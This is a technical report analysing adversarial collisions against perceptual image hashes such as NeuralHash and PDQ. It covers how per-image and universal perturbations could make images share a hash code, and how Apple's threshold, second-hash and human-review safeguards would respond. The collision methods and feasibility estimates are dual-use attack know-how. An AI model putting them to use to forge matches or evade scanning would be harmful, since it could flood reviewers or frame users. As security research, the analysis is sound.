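Struppek and colleagues tested NeuralHash on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They had no access to the real database of abuse images, so they used the codes of 20,580 dog pictures instead. They gave 90.81% of the photographs the same code as one of the dog pictures.

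The target for each photograph was the dog picture whose code was already nearest to its own. If each bit were an independent coin flip, the nearest of 20,580 codes would differ in about 29 bits, compared with 48 for a dog picture chosen at random (own arithmetic). The 90.81% is therefore the success rate for colliding with some entry in a large database. The rate could be lower for colliding with one particular entry, which is closer to what a universal pattern would have to do.

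Most of the altered pictures contained patches of colour, which the team describes as sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. The pictures had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.965. This measure compares brightness, contrast and structure, and identical pictures score 1. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer call their own changes "minuscule", but the averages they report on the same measure are only 0.61 to 0.76.

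The largest change to any value averaged 0.31. If that is on the network's scale from −1 to 1, it is about 40 out of 255, four times the usual limit for universal patterns. The average Euclidean length was about 2,650 on the 0-to-255 scale, but the change was spread over more pixels than in the earlier experiments, so a typical value changed by only about 4 (own arithmetic). Overall, these perturbations are about as strong as a universal pattern of length 2,000 on a smaller picture, but their largest changes are much greater.

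When Struppek and colleagues only wanted to change at least one bit of a photograph's code, they succeeded with every photograph, and the average perturbation was about 29 times shorter than the one needed to produce a chosen code (own arithmetic). This gap looks much wider than the one for classifiers, since a single wrong bit prevents an exact match.

Each of these collisions used its own perturbation. For the roughly 9,080 successes on NeuralHash, each perturbation was computed separately and aimed at the nearest dog image. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's opening figure is closer to a collapse because all its pictures share the code of the first, but each picture was still changed separately. An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for every image can probably give most of a collection the same code. Neither paper tested adding the same pattern to many images, so neither gives a collapse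 rate for a universal perturbation.

### What happens when two pictures blend

One experiment looked at how NeuralHash responds to gradual change, without using the network's weights. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, took two unrelated photographs and blended them pixel by pixel:

blend = α × first picture + (1 − α) × second picture

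As α rises from 0 to 1, the second picture fades into the first. At each stage they computed the blend's code and its Hamming similarity (the share of matching bits) to each original's code.

Bhatia and Meng argue that an ideal hash would treat a half-and-half blend of two images as a new picture, with a random-looking code that matches each original's code on about half the bits. Similarity to each original should stay near 0.5 across most of the blending range and jump to 1 only when the blend looks like that original. Instead, similarity to one original rose and similarity to the other fell, both roughly linearly. The average over a large set of pairs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, showed the same pattern, with narrow 99% confidence intervals.

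A made-up four-bit hash shows how this could happen. Suppose its scores just before the threshold change in exact proportion to the blend.

| Blend | Four scores | Code | Bits shared with A | Bits shared with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all A | 3, 3, −2, −1 | 1100 | 4 | 2 |
| 75% A | 2.5, 1.75, −2, −0.25 | 1100 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% A | 2, 0.5, −2, 0.5 | 1101 | 3 | 3 |
| 25% A | 1.5, −0.75, −2, 1.25 | 1001 | 2 | 4 |
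| all B | 1, −2, −2, 2 | 1001 | 2 | 4 |

The bits on which A and B agree never change, and each of the others flips once, at its own point along the way. With 96 bits, about 48 would flip, and the steps would form roughly a straight line. Halfway, the code would share about 72 bits with each original, a similarity of 0.75 (own arithmetic).

The experiment establishes that the code changes gradually and predictably between two photographs, but it doesn't show that the network is linear. Bhatia and Meng measured codes, not scores, and scores that followed a curve would produce much the same result as long as each bit flipped only once and the flips were spread out. Averaging over many pairs also smooths out irregularities in individual pairs.

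That was still enough to predict codes fairly well. By mixing pictures from a set of 250, Bhatia and Meng produced images whose codes agreed with a chosen target's code about six standard deviations more than chance would predict, on average over 150 targets. This is a similarity of roughly 0.8, so around 19 bits were wrong (own arithmetic). They found no exact collisions. The mixtures were new images rather than photographs with a faint pattern added, and they often resembled the target's source picture in colour and shape. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the hash giving similar images similar codes, as it is designed to do.

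NeuralHash codes contain a little information about what a picture shows. Struppek and colleagues trained a small network to predict a photograph's ImageNet label from its 96-bit hash alone, and it was right 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses.

The blending experiment also adds a different change to each picture. Moving picture B a tenth of the way towards picture A means adding a tenth of the difference between them, and that difference depends on B. A later section discusses whether a gradual response to blends makes a universal pattern more likely to work.

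Bhatia and Meng propose a simple repair, passing the finished 96-bit code through SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Identical codes still match afterwards, but codes that differ in even one bit become unrelated. In their tests the straight lines disappeared and near-collisions became much harder to produce. But the repair doesn't prevent exact collisions, and it also rules out legitimate uses of near-matches. Judging by McKeown and Buchanan's compression test, a system that relied on exact matches would miss many ordinary copies.

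### Between a collision and an accusation

A picture with the same code as a listed image would not by itself have led to a report under Apple's plan. An attacker would first have needed to know a listed code, and the database on each device was encrypted. Educated Guesswork predicts that some codes would have become known anyway. An attacker who knew one would still have faced three more safeguards, none of which anyone has tested in actual use.

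The first was a minimum number of matches. In its security review of the plan, Apple (2021) expected to start with a threshold of 30 matching images per account. A technique called threshold secret sharing enforced it. In Apple's example, a program splits a secret into a thousand shares, any ten of which can reconstruct it, while nine reveal nothing. Below the threshold, Apple's servers could neither open the records of the matches nor count them. David Forsyth, a computer-vision researcher to whom Apple had shown its test material, stressed in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021) that a single false positive therefore raises no alert.

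Apple based its threshold of 30 matches on an estimate of accidental matches. It compared 100 million harmless photographs with the database and found 3 false matches, then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million to be safe. It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of five million photographs would still meet that target if the errors were independent (own arithmetic).

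The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. An attacker who sends someone 30 altered pictures causes 30 related errors, and a universal pattern that made images hash to a listed code would do the same with any 30 pictures. Errors may also cluster without an attacker, because unmodified photographs of faces sometimes collide. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports that no independent study has confirmed Apple's figure.

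The second safeguard targeted deliberate collisions. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check a low-resolution version of each matching picture with another perceptual hash, which Apple kept secret. This check only helps if the two hashes fail on different pictures. Educated Guesswork points out that if the second code were a cryptographic hash of the first, it would look completely different, but every collision in the first would still be a collision in the second.

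A small test supports the idea. Brad Dwyer of Roboflow, a computer-vision company, took the colliding pair from August 2021 and asked CLIP which common English words were closest to each picture. "Dog" came second for the real photograph of a dog, while the artificial picture's closest words included "generated" and "computed". CLIP was not fooled, but this was only one pair, and nobody had designed it to fool CLIP. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that some collisions also work on hashes with a different length or network, so a second hash that resembles the first might offer less protection than it appears to.

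In the last step, Apple's reviewers would look at the low-resolution pictures and report the account only if the pictures showed abuse. Otherwise, Apple says, the reviewers would not disable the account or file a report, and would pass the case to its engineers. Because of this review, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver thought an attacker could do little more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images until they implement a filter", MacRumors reports. But Struppek and colleagues warn that large numbers of false alarms could overwhelm a system that depends partly on people.

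If many images collapsed onto one listed code, the matches should be fairly easy to filter, because they would all point to the same entry. The encrypted record that accompanied each picture contained its NeuralHash code, so Apple could have seen the repetition, but only after an account passed the threshold. It could then have ignored matches to that code or checked them more strictly on its servers. Removing the entry from users' devices would have taken longer, since the database was part of the operating system and Apple did not plan to update it separately. If Apple ignored the code altogether, the system would also no longer detect the real image behind it.

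## Why might no single pattern collapse many images to one hash?

At least one research team has tried to make many photographs share a single hash code and failed. In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) studied how a government could misuse image scanning on phones to watch a place. If the list of forbidden codes secretly included codes for photographs of a certain room, the scanner would report pictures that visitors took there. But photographs of one place have many different codes. In their tests, 1,000 well-chosen codes matched only 22% of users' photographs of the Leaning Tower of Pisa under NeuralHash, and 11% under PDQ, a 256-bit hash that Facebook released in 2019.

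If an object in the room could give every photograph the same hash, one entry on the list would be enough to match them all. Hooda and colleagues tried to make such an object with techniques that work against classifiers, but failed. They suspect this is because classifiers and perceptual hashes tolerate different changes to an image. A classifier learns to recognise a stop sign from many angles, so it relies on broad features that an object can imitate. NeuralHash and PDQ tolerate only small changes, and rotating a picture by 5 degrees changes more than 10% of their hash bits.

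The paper doesn't describe the attempt in any detail, so the failure is fairly weak evidence. An object also has to work from every angle and covers only part of the picture, whereas a digital pattern can change every pixel. But an object has no perturbation budget, and all the photographs it has to affect show the same room.

Three more general arguments also suggest that a shared code is hard to reach, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real hash.

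### Moving every image by the same amount

Suppose that a pattern v shifts every image's embedding by the same amount d. If e(x) is the embedding of image x, then e(x + v) = e(x) + d. For any two images x and y, the difference between the embeddings stays exactly what it was:

e(x + v) − e(y + v) = e(x) − e(y)

Adding one pattern shifts all the images by the same amount, so it doesn't bring them closer together. They can still end up with the same code, because NeuralHash keeps only the sign of each of its 96 scores. But the shift must move them all to the same side of all 96 hyperplanes, so it must exceed their spread on every score at once.

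We can estimate how large the shift must be by assuming that the scores are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker picks a code, and the pattern moves every score by s towards the side that the code requires. Each bit of an image's hash then matches the code with probability Φ(s), the share of that normal distribution below s, and all 96 bits match with probability Φ(s)⁹⁶. The table shows the results, which were calculated for this report. Its last two columns are for systems that accept near-matches.

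| Shift on every score | Each bit right | All 96 bits right | At most 2 bits wrong | At most 9 bits wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 84% | 6 in 100 million | 11 in a million | 5% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.13% | 4% | 89% |
| 2 | 98% | 11% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A shift of one standard deviation looks effective on any single bit but almost never produces the whole code. A shift of three standard deviations produces it for most images. In this model, a typical image is √96, or about 9.8, away from the centre of the cloud, and a shift of two standard deviations on every score moves it by 19.6 (own arithmetic). The pattern would therefore have to move each image about twice as far as the image's own content moves it from the centre.

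Tang, Ye and colleagues (2024) give a brief version of this argument in *Once and for All*, where they computed universal patterns against hashes that retrieve photographs of faces. Their patterns push codes away from the average code of the whole collection. They remark that the extreme case, in which every bit differs from the average code, is hardly achievable for all the images at once.

The assumption of independent bits is roughly right for ordinary photographs. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* tested it on the NeuralHash codes of 30,000 pictures without people. Two independent, evenly balanced bits should agree about half the time, and only 0.22% of the pairs of bits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time. For faces, the figure was 14%, which a later section discusses. Testing bits in pairs can miss dependence among larger groups, but McKeown and Buchanan's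 measurements limit how much this could matter. The distances they measured between NeuralHash codes vary about as much as they would if each code had 69 independent, evenly balanced bits. With 69 bits instead of 96, a shift of one would give the chosen code to 7 in a million images, a shift of two to 20%, and a shift of three to 91% (own arithmetic), so the attacker would still need a shift of about two or more to reach many images.

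The calculation applies only to hashes that spread images well over the possible codes. With Wavehash, an older method, McKeown and Buchanan found groups of over 20,000 photographs that shared a code without any attack.

The assumption that every image moves by the same amount is much less secure. Bhatia and Meng's blending experiment can't confirm it, because each picture received a different change. A pattern might also shrink the differences between images, which is the best reply to the argument. If it moved every score by one standard deviation and halved the spread, the effect would equal a shift of two standard deviations, and 11% of images would get the chosen code. If it reduced the spread to a third, 88% would (own arithmetic). Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer point out that when two images collide inside the network, they also get the same final hash, whatever the later steps are. A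 pattern that drew the embeddings together would therefore not have to get each of the 96 bits right separately.

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a single pattern can bring the hashes of many images closer together. They computed a pattern from 1,400 photographs of 28 people, with pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, and added it to more than 11,000 other photographs of the same people. When they plotted the 64-bit hashes in two dimensions, most of the altered photographs gathered around a new centre. The effect was weaker on a network the pattern was not made for.

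But a t-SNE plot keeps similar codes near each other without preserving distances, so it can't show how many bits still differed or how many photographs had exactly the same code. The hash's designers also train it to give photographs of the same person similar codes, so the pattern had to move 28 groups rather than 11,000 unrelated pictures. This made the hash an easier target than NeuralHash.

### How near-matches change the calculation

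Hooda and colleagues counted two NeuralHash codes as a match if they differed in at most 10% of their bits, or 9 of the 96. In the table, a shift of 1.5 gives only 0.13% of images the exact code but brings 89% within 9 bits of it. For half the images to match, the shift must be about 2.4 if the codes must match exactly and about 1.3 if up to 9 wrong bits are allowed (own arithmetic).

If a system tolerates a certain percentage of wrong bits, most images match once the average share of wrong bits falls below that percentage. Making the hash longer then adds little protection, although it would add a lot if the system required exact matches.

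The choice of threshold can therefore matter more than the length of the code. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's hashes, cites PDQ's developers as saying that a difference of 30 or fewer of the 256 bits is a good sign of a match. Hooda and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 83 bits (32.5%). If PDQ's bits behaved like those in the model, half the images would match a chosen code after a shift of about 1.2 under the 30-bit threshold, but only 0.45 under the 83-bit threshold (own arithmetic).

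The 83-bit threshold is deliberately generous. Hooda and colleagues set both thresholds where harmless images were just beginning to match, and about 1% of harmless images matched something on a list of roughly 100,000 codes. For NeuralHash, treating the hash as 96 independent coin flips gives about 2 in a trillion (own arithmetic). Some of the matches may be between pictures that really are similar, but the gap suggests that the coin-flip model is unreliable for rare events, including the tiny probabilities in the table's upper rows.

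A stricter threshold makes a shared hash harder to reach, but it also makes the scanner miss more altered copies. Hooda and colleagues estimate that reducing the risk of surveillance would require lowering NeuralHash's threshold from 10% of the bits to about 2%. The share of moderately altered copies that the scanner recognised would then fall from about 40% to about 2%.

Near-matches help an attacker less if the altered images have to match one another instead of a listed code. After a shift of 1.5, the altered images differ from the chosen code by about 6 bits on average, and from each other by about 12. Although 89% of the images are within 9 bits of the chosen code, fewer than a quarter of the pairs are within 9 bits of each other (own arithmetic).

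### Why changing a code is so much easier

A high fooling rate is weak evidence that a pattern could give many images the same hash. A pattern can change each image's hash by flipping a single bit, which can differ from image to image, but giving all the images the same hash requires all 96 bits to match across them.

In the common-shift model, a shift of 0.1 flips each bit with a probability of about 4%. With 96 bits, at least one flips in 98% of images, so the fooling rate is 98%. But only about 2 in 10²⁶ images get the chosen code (own arithmetic), so there is almost no collapse.

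Bhatia and Meng changed a photograph's NeuralHash code in all 10,000 of their tests by mixing in a faint trace of an unrelated picture. The altered photographs had an average structural similarity of 0.981 to the originals. But the researchers found no exact collisions when they searched for mixtures with a chosen code. They also adjusted the strength of the trace for each photograph, so a pattern of one fixed strength might not change every code.

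Accepting near-matches narrows this gap from both sides, because a small change no longer counts as a different code and a small error no longer prevents a match. If the system requires exact matches, the shift that gives half the images a chosen code is about 140 times larger than the one that changes half the codes. If it accepts up to 9 wrong bits, the ratio is only about 5 (own arithmetic). The fooling rate is therefore better evidence of collapse in a tolerant system, but a change large enough to prevent a match may still give each image a different code. In Hooda and colleagues' tests, photographs in which a person filled more than 35% of the picture never matched the NeuralHash codes made from the empty room, but they didn't share a common code either.

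Tests of image retrieval have the same limitation. With one of Tang and colleagues' patterns, a standard measure of how well a photograph retrieves other pictures of the same person fell from 91% to 5%. This measure would fall similarly whether the pattern gave all the photographs the same code or scattered their codes at random. Of their published results, only the plot described above helps distinguish these two cases.

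### How many codes can one pattern control?

Fort's formula suggests that one pattern can steer very few images when the output is a hash. It limits the number of images to log N / log C, where N is the number of regions within reach of an image and C is the number of possible outputs. A pattern that steers 100 images among 1,000 labels implies that N is about 10³⁰⁰. A 96-bit hash has about 10²⁸·⁹ codes, so the same N would be enough for only about 10 images (300 / 28.9 ≈ 10.4, own arithmetic).

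Small changes to the assumptions don't change the estimate much. Starting from the 160 images that Fort steered with full success raises it from 10 images to 16. If the attacker doesn't care which code the images share, the estimate rises by one, because the first image can have any code. Accepting up to 9 wrong bits raises the estimate from 10 to 17 (own arithmetic).

Fort did not apply the formula to hashes, and there are several reasons why 10 could be too high:

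- The value of N comes from patterns without a size limit, and a pattern limited to 10 per pixel would probably reach fewer regions.
- Fort warns that the search's preference for easier images may have inflated the count.
- Images that respond alike can be impossible to bring together. Suppose that a pattern can move a score by at most 1, by the same amount in every image. Two images with scores of 1.5 and −1.5 will then always differ in that bit, however many regions surround each of them.

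The estimate could also be much too low. N describes a classifier with 1,000 labels, and a hash with 2⁹⁶ codes may divide the same space into far more regions. The formula ignores the combinations of regions around several images. It also assumes that images respond independently, and for classifiers this assumption badly underestimates how many images can share a label.

An estimate based on the size of the pattern also gives a similarly small number of images. In Struppek and colleagues' experiment, the perturbation that gave one photograph a chosen NeuralHash code had an average length of about 2,650. If the perturbations for n images are perpendicular to one another, the combined pattern has a length of √n × 2,650. A NeuralHash pattern that changes each value by at most 10 can have a length of up to about 6,235, which is enough for 5 images. The same calculation gave about 1,500 images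 for classifiers, because changing a label takes a much shorter perturbation (own arithmetic).

The estimate of 5 images is rough. A single shared code would usually be farther away than the nearest codes that Struppek and colleagues aimed at, and their largest pixel changes were well above 10. Like Fort's formula, the estimate assumes the images have nothing in common. The best objection to both is that a pattern may contain features that affect many images in the same way, so the attacker wouldn't need a separate part of the pattern for each image.

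### Why success on seen images may not carry over

Even if a search found a pattern that gave many images the same code, the pattern might not work on images outside the search. A pattern for NeuralHash has 388,800 adjustable values, and each image in the search adds 96 conditions, so 4,050 images give as many conditions as there are values (own arithmetic). If the scores responded linearly to the pattern, the conditions were independent and the pattern could be any size, a search on that many images or fewer could satisfy every condition without finding anything the images have in common. A new image would add 96 conditions that the search had not taken into account.

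Convincing evidence of a universal collapse would therefore have to come from unseen images, preferably with a pattern computed from many more than 4,050.

The best reply to this argument is that universal patterns for classifiers usually work on new images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that about 2,000 images are enough to compute a pattern with a fooling rate of at least 50%. That rate counts any change of label, but Hirano and Takemoto's targeted patterns, which push images toward one chosen label, also worked on unseen photographs.

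Some hashes also respond to features that have a similar effect across many images. In *AdvHash*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a visible patch that moves the hash codes of images from one category towards a single chosen code, so that a search with any of those images returns pictures from another category. Each patch works for only one starting category, and the images' codes only have to land near the chosen code. *Targeted Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Hash Networks* (Meng, Chen and Cao, 2024) and *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Attack for Deep Hashing* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also study targeted universal attacks on deep hashes.

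However, the hashes that Hu and colleagues attacked give similar codes to images of the same category, so an attacker can aim for features the network associates with the target category. Apple trained NeuralHash to tell different pictures apart even when they show the same kind of thing. NeuralHash may therefore have no equivalent of the "golf ball" features that let one pattern give many images the same label. Hooda and colleagues suspected something similar after their own attempt failed.

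## Why might one pattern collapse many images to one hash after all?

If a hash's scores were linear in the pixels, a strong enough pattern would give every image the same code. The pattern would shift every image's scores by the same amount, and because the code keeps only the signs of the scores, a large enough shift would make those signs the same for all images. The previous section treated this common shift as an obstacle because it preserves the differences between images, but those differences would no longer affect the code.

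### When the pattern fixes every sign

In a linear hash, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If wᵢ is the list of weights for bit i, then adding the pattern v at strength s to image x gives the score

wᵢ · (x + s v) = wᵢ · x + s (wᵢ · v)

The first term depends on the image but not on s, while the second grows with s. Once the second term is larger in magnitude than the first for every image and every bit, each bit takes the sign of wᵢ · v, so every image gets the same hash as the pattern alone.

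This happens in an invented two-bit hash. Each picture has two pixels, a and b, which can be negative, as on NeuralHash's scale. The two scores are a + b and a − b. The pattern (1, −3) has scores −2 and 4, which give the code 01.

| Picture | Scores | Code | Scores with the pattern | Code | Scores with three times the pattern | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 4, 2 | 11 | 2, 6 | 11 | −2, 14 | 01 |
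| (−2, 1) | −1, −3 | 00 | −3, 1 | 01 | −7, 9 | 01 |
| (1, −2) | −1, 3 | 01 | −3, 7 | 01 | −7, 15 | 01 |
| (1, 2) | 3, −1 | 10 | 1, 3 | 11 | −3, 11 | 01 |

The four pictures start with four different codes. Adding the pattern once reduces these to two, and adding it three times reduces them to one. The scores of the first two pictures differ by 5 throughout, but by the end this difference no longer affects any bit.

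How strong the pattern must be depends on which weighted sums the hash uses. In the common-shift model, half the images receive a chosen 96-bit code when every score shifts by about 2.4 standard deviations. If the weights are random, an average photograph, with a length of 50,000, has a typical component of 129 in any one random direction, so a pattern with a length of about 3,000 would be enough. Such a pattern just fits within a budget of 10 per pixel. If the scores are instead the average brightness of 96 squares, and this brightness varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 50, the pattern would have to change every pixel by about 120 out of 255, twelve times the budget (own arithmetic). Simple perceptual hashes are closer to the second case, because they compare coarse areas of light and dark.

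NeuralHash's sensitivity is harder to estimate, but the collisions that Struppek and colleagues made one photograph at a time give a rough idea. Their average perturbation had a length of about 2,650 and had to flip about 29 bits. If it moved the scores behind those bits independently, moving one score by one standard deviation takes a length of about 490. Suppose also that every photograph responds to a pattern in the same way, which is the most favourable assumption for the attacker. A pattern that changes each pixel value by about 19 out of 255 would then give half of all photographs exactly the same code, and a change of about 10 would bring half of them within 9 bits of that code (own arithmetic).

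The second figure is the usual budget. The previous section estimated that a pattern could steer only about 5 images with the same perturbations, assuming the images had nothing in common. The two results are so far apart because they rest on opposite assumptions about how much images share, which nobody has measured for NeuralHash.

Results from classifiers suggest that real images share less than the favourable estimate requires. The original universal patterns had a length of 2,000, about 38 times the shortest perturbation for a single photograph. The pattern of 19 out of 255 is only about 4.5 times as long as the NeuralHash perturbations. If NeuralHash also required a ratio of 38, the pattern would need to change each value by about 160 out of 255 (own arithmetic). That probably overstates the difficulty, since Struppek and colleagues' perturbations were not the shortest possible. Still,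 the pattern needed could be anything from hard to see to strong enough to obliterate the picture.

### Where linearity stops helping

The blending experiment by Bhatia and Meng is the main evidence that NeuralHash is approximately linear. Each of their blends mixed a different pair of photographs, but the same operation can also describe a universal pattern. If A is a fixed photograph and x is any other picture, then

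α A + (1 − α) x = (1 − α) × [x + (α / (1 − α)) A]

The factor in front of the bracket doesn't affect a linear hash's code, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number changes no signs. Blending many pictures with A would therefore have the same effect on their codes as adding one pattern, a scaled copy of A, to all of them.

However, photographs make poor universal patterns. A budget of 10 out of 255 limits A to about 7% of the blend. If similarity rises linearly with A's share, only three or four of the roughly 48 differing bits would change to match A. To come within 9 bits of A's code on average, the blends would have to be about 81% A (own arithmetic), and they would then mostly look like A.

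A faint pattern would need to use directions to which the network is far more sensitive. Bhatia and Meng did not test whether the network's response in such directions is linear, or whether it is similar across images. Even in their tests, the effect depended on the pair of photographs. For a few pairs, changing the code required so much of the second photograph that the structural similarity to the original fell below 0.7.

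Pixel values also have limits, which a linear model leaves out. A white pixel can't become any brighter, so part of the pattern is lost wherever a picture is already close to 0 or 255. This affects few values in most photographs at a budget of 10, but it affects many when the pattern is much stronger, and eventually it helps the attacker. A pattern that adds or subtracts 255 at every value turns every picture into the same picture of zeros and 255s. Any hash must give identical pictures the same code, so a budget of 255 guarantees complete collapse for every hash. The smallest budget that would achieve this is unknown.

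Some systems also normalise each picture, adjusting its values before computing the hash. If the system compares parts of a picture with the picture's own average, brightening the whole picture evenly has no effect. If it divides the values by the picture's contrast, the same pattern has less influence on a high-contrast photograph than on a foggy one. Either way, a pattern's effect is no longer quite the same for every image.

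### The pattern's own hash as the target

A pattern can determine the output even if the network isn't linear. In classifiers, as an earlier section described, the features in a universal pattern can outweigh those in the picture. If the same happened in a hash network, the embedding of every altered image would point in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the pattern alone, and the images would receive the pattern's hash. The attacker would then naturally discover the shared hash after computing the pattern, much as the dominant labels surprised the people who first found them.

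An attacker who only wants many images to share a code could accept any of the 2⁹⁶ possible codes, but one who needs a particular code would need a pattern that outweighs the pictures and also has that code itself. Finding a pattern with the right code looks much easier than making it outweigh the pictures. Struppek and colleagues used StyleGAN, a network that generates images, to produce several artificial pictures with the same NeuralHash code as a chosen photograph, so a single code can cover quite different pictures.

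But the pattern has to dominate a hash far more thoroughly than a classifier, where it only has to raise one label above the rest. Suppose the altered image's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with those of the pattern alone. That would be overwhelming dominance in a classifier, but in a 96-bit hash, about 9 bits would still differ from the pattern's code on average. For half the images to receive that exact code, the pattern's contribution to the scores would have to be about 44 times as strong as the original image's. These figures are this report's own arithmetic and assume independent, normally distributed scores.

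The figure is so high because a typical pattern, like a typical photograph, has a few scores close to zero, and the picture can easily change their signs. If the pattern's scores were all equally far from zero, a contribution 2.4 times as strong as the picture's would be enough, as in the common-shift model. Simply making the pattern stronger than the picture is therefore an inefficient way to produce an exact collapse, unless the pattern also affects all the bits about equally. For near-matches, the required ratios are much closer, at about 3.3 for a typical pattern and 1.3 for one with equal scores (own arithmetic).

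### One pattern that decodes the same way on many photographs

There is at least one kind of network for which a faint pattern does fix a detailed output on almost any photograph. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), whose first two authors also led the study of dominance in classifiers, describe it in *UDH*, short for Universal Deep Hiding. The method hides one picture inside another. An encoder network turns the secret picture into a pattern without using the photograph that will carry it. The sender adds the pattern to any photograph, and a decoder network recovers the secret picture from the result. The team trained the two networks together to make this quantity small:

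‖pattern‖ + 0.75 × ‖recovered secret − secret‖

The first part keeps the pattern faint, and the second keeps the recovery accurate. On 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet photographs, on average, the pattern changed each value by 2.35 out of 255 and the recovered secrets differed from the originals by 3.56. When the decoder received the pattern without a photograph, the error was 1.98, so the photograph made surprisingly little difference.

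The output also contains far more information than a perceptual hash. A secret picture of this size has 49,152 values. When the team hid barcodes instead, using networks trained to withstand several kinds of distortion, the decoder recovered 256 bits with 100% accuracy and 1,024 bits with 99.9%. *Universal Perturbation-based Secret Key-Controlled Data Hiding* (2023) hides several secret pictures in one universal pattern, from which a decoder extracts a different picture for each key.

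A faint pattern added to the pixels can therefore determine hundreds of output bits, whatever the photograph. Any proof that no universal pattern can collapse a perceptual hash would have to rely on some property of the hash, because an argument based only on faint patterns and varied photographs would also rule out Universal Deep Hiding.

The obvious objection is that the decoder was trained for exactly this task. Zhang and colleagues explain its success by frequency. Photographs consist mainly of gradual changes, while the hidden patterns consist of fine, repetitive detail, and the decoder has learned to respond to the fine detail and ignore the rest. Brightening the altered picture evenly by 50 out of 255 left the error at 3.5. Adding random noise to the cover gave it fine detail of its own and raised the error to 10.6 for noise of up to 10 out of 255, and to 52.3 for noise of up to 50.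 JPEG compression, which mainly removes fine detail, raised the error to 57.0 unless the team had trained the networks to handle it.

A perceptual hash is meant to do almost the reverse, responding to what the photograph shows and ignoring faint changes. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, heavy compression changed NeuralHash codes by less than one bit on average, so NeuralHash doesn't depend much on ordinary fine detail. But it can still respond strongly to unusual fine detail. Otherwise, single-image collisions would be much harder to make.

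One of the team's smaller experiments comes somewhat closer to the case of a fixed hash. They took a decoder from an older hiding method, in which the pattern depends on the photograph, and kept its weights fixed while they trained a new encoder that never used the photograph. The recovered secrets had an average error of only 1.96. But the team measured this with no photograph under the pattern, and the decoder had already learned to recover hidden pictures. The experiment shows that an encoder can adapt to an existing decoder, but not that one can make an ordinary perceptual hash treat photographs as background.

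Networks can be sensitive to fine patterns without any such training. *deep steganography*, a page on the research of Philipp Benz, who helped develop Universal Deep Hiding, describes later work that attempts to explain both hidden pictures and universal attacks on classifiers with the same frequency analysis. If hash networks share this sensitivity, Universal Deep Hiding is a better guide to them than the objection suggests. NeuralHash uses a convolutional network, as many classifiers do, but it was trained differently.

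### Universal patterns against image search

Researchers have used universal patterns against systems that search for images by comparing embeddings or codes. They usually want to stop an altered picture from finding its matches. Scattering the pictures across many outputs would achieve this just as well as collapsing them onto one.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) made what they describe as the first such attack, in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*. The systems they attacked represent each picture by an embedding and return the pictures whose embeddings are closest, without producing a hash code. The team computed patterns from 1,691 photographs and compared three ways of disrupting the search:

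- The label-based version groups similar pictures, trains a classifier to recognise the groups, and looks for a pattern that fools it.
- The pair-based version moves each altered picture away from its nearest group and towards its farthest.
- The list-based version tries to reverse the whole ranking of search results.

The list-based patterns lowered retrieval scores by 48% to 68% on average, depending on the network, while the label-based ones lowered them by 15% to 62%. The gap was especially wide for one version of ResNet-101, at 24% for label-based patterns and 68% for list-based ones. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on evidence from classifiers, because a pattern that changes labels well may have a much smaller effect on the embedding that a hash would be computed from.

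The pair-based and list-based searches aim to separate each picture from its old neighbours. Pictures from different groups can have different farthest groups, so the method doesn't require them all to move to the same place. The examples suggest that many did anyway. Altered photographs of buildings returned pictures of dogs under the label-based attack, and mostly sculptures and oil paintings under the other two. Li and colleagues also tested 100 altered photographs on Google Images, where about 63% of the original results disappeared. They did not measure how close the altered pictures were to one another in either case.

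Tang and colleagues attacked face hashes of 32 and 64 bits. They found the centre of the collection by taking a majority vote on each bit, then pushed the codes away from it. Because a single centre might be difficult to work with directly, they also used the centres of randomly chosen groups of people in the search.

Pushing codes away from one centre also draws them together. If a 64-bit code differs from the centre in d bits, it differs from the centre's opposite in 64 − d bits. Moving every code as far as possible from the centre therefore moves them all as close as possible to that opposite code. Tang and colleagues give this as the reason most of the altered photographs gathered around a new centre in their plot. Their attack comes closer than most to a deliberate attempt at collapse, even though its purpose was to protect people's privacy by preventing matches.

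In a follow-up, *Three-in-One*, the same group (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that using a single overall centre made the search difficult. They instead moved each photograph away from the centre of that person's own photographs, as well as from the centres of random groups. Different people have different centres, and the opposites of those centres are different codes, so this objective doesn't explicitly push the photographs towards a shared code. In the team's plots, however, the altered photographs still form clusters away from the originals. One pattern may be unable to send 28 people's photographs to 28 different codes. If they must all share a code, the one farthest from the 28 centres on average is again the opposite of the majority vote.

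The table gives retrieval scores (mean average precision, where 100% is perfect) for the networks that each team used to compute its patterns.

| Attack | Output | Moves altered images away from | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, one ResNet-101 system on Oxford buildings | embedding | their original neighbours | 86% | 32% |
| Tang and colleagues, eight face hashes | 64 bits | one overall centre | 86–96% | 5–8% |
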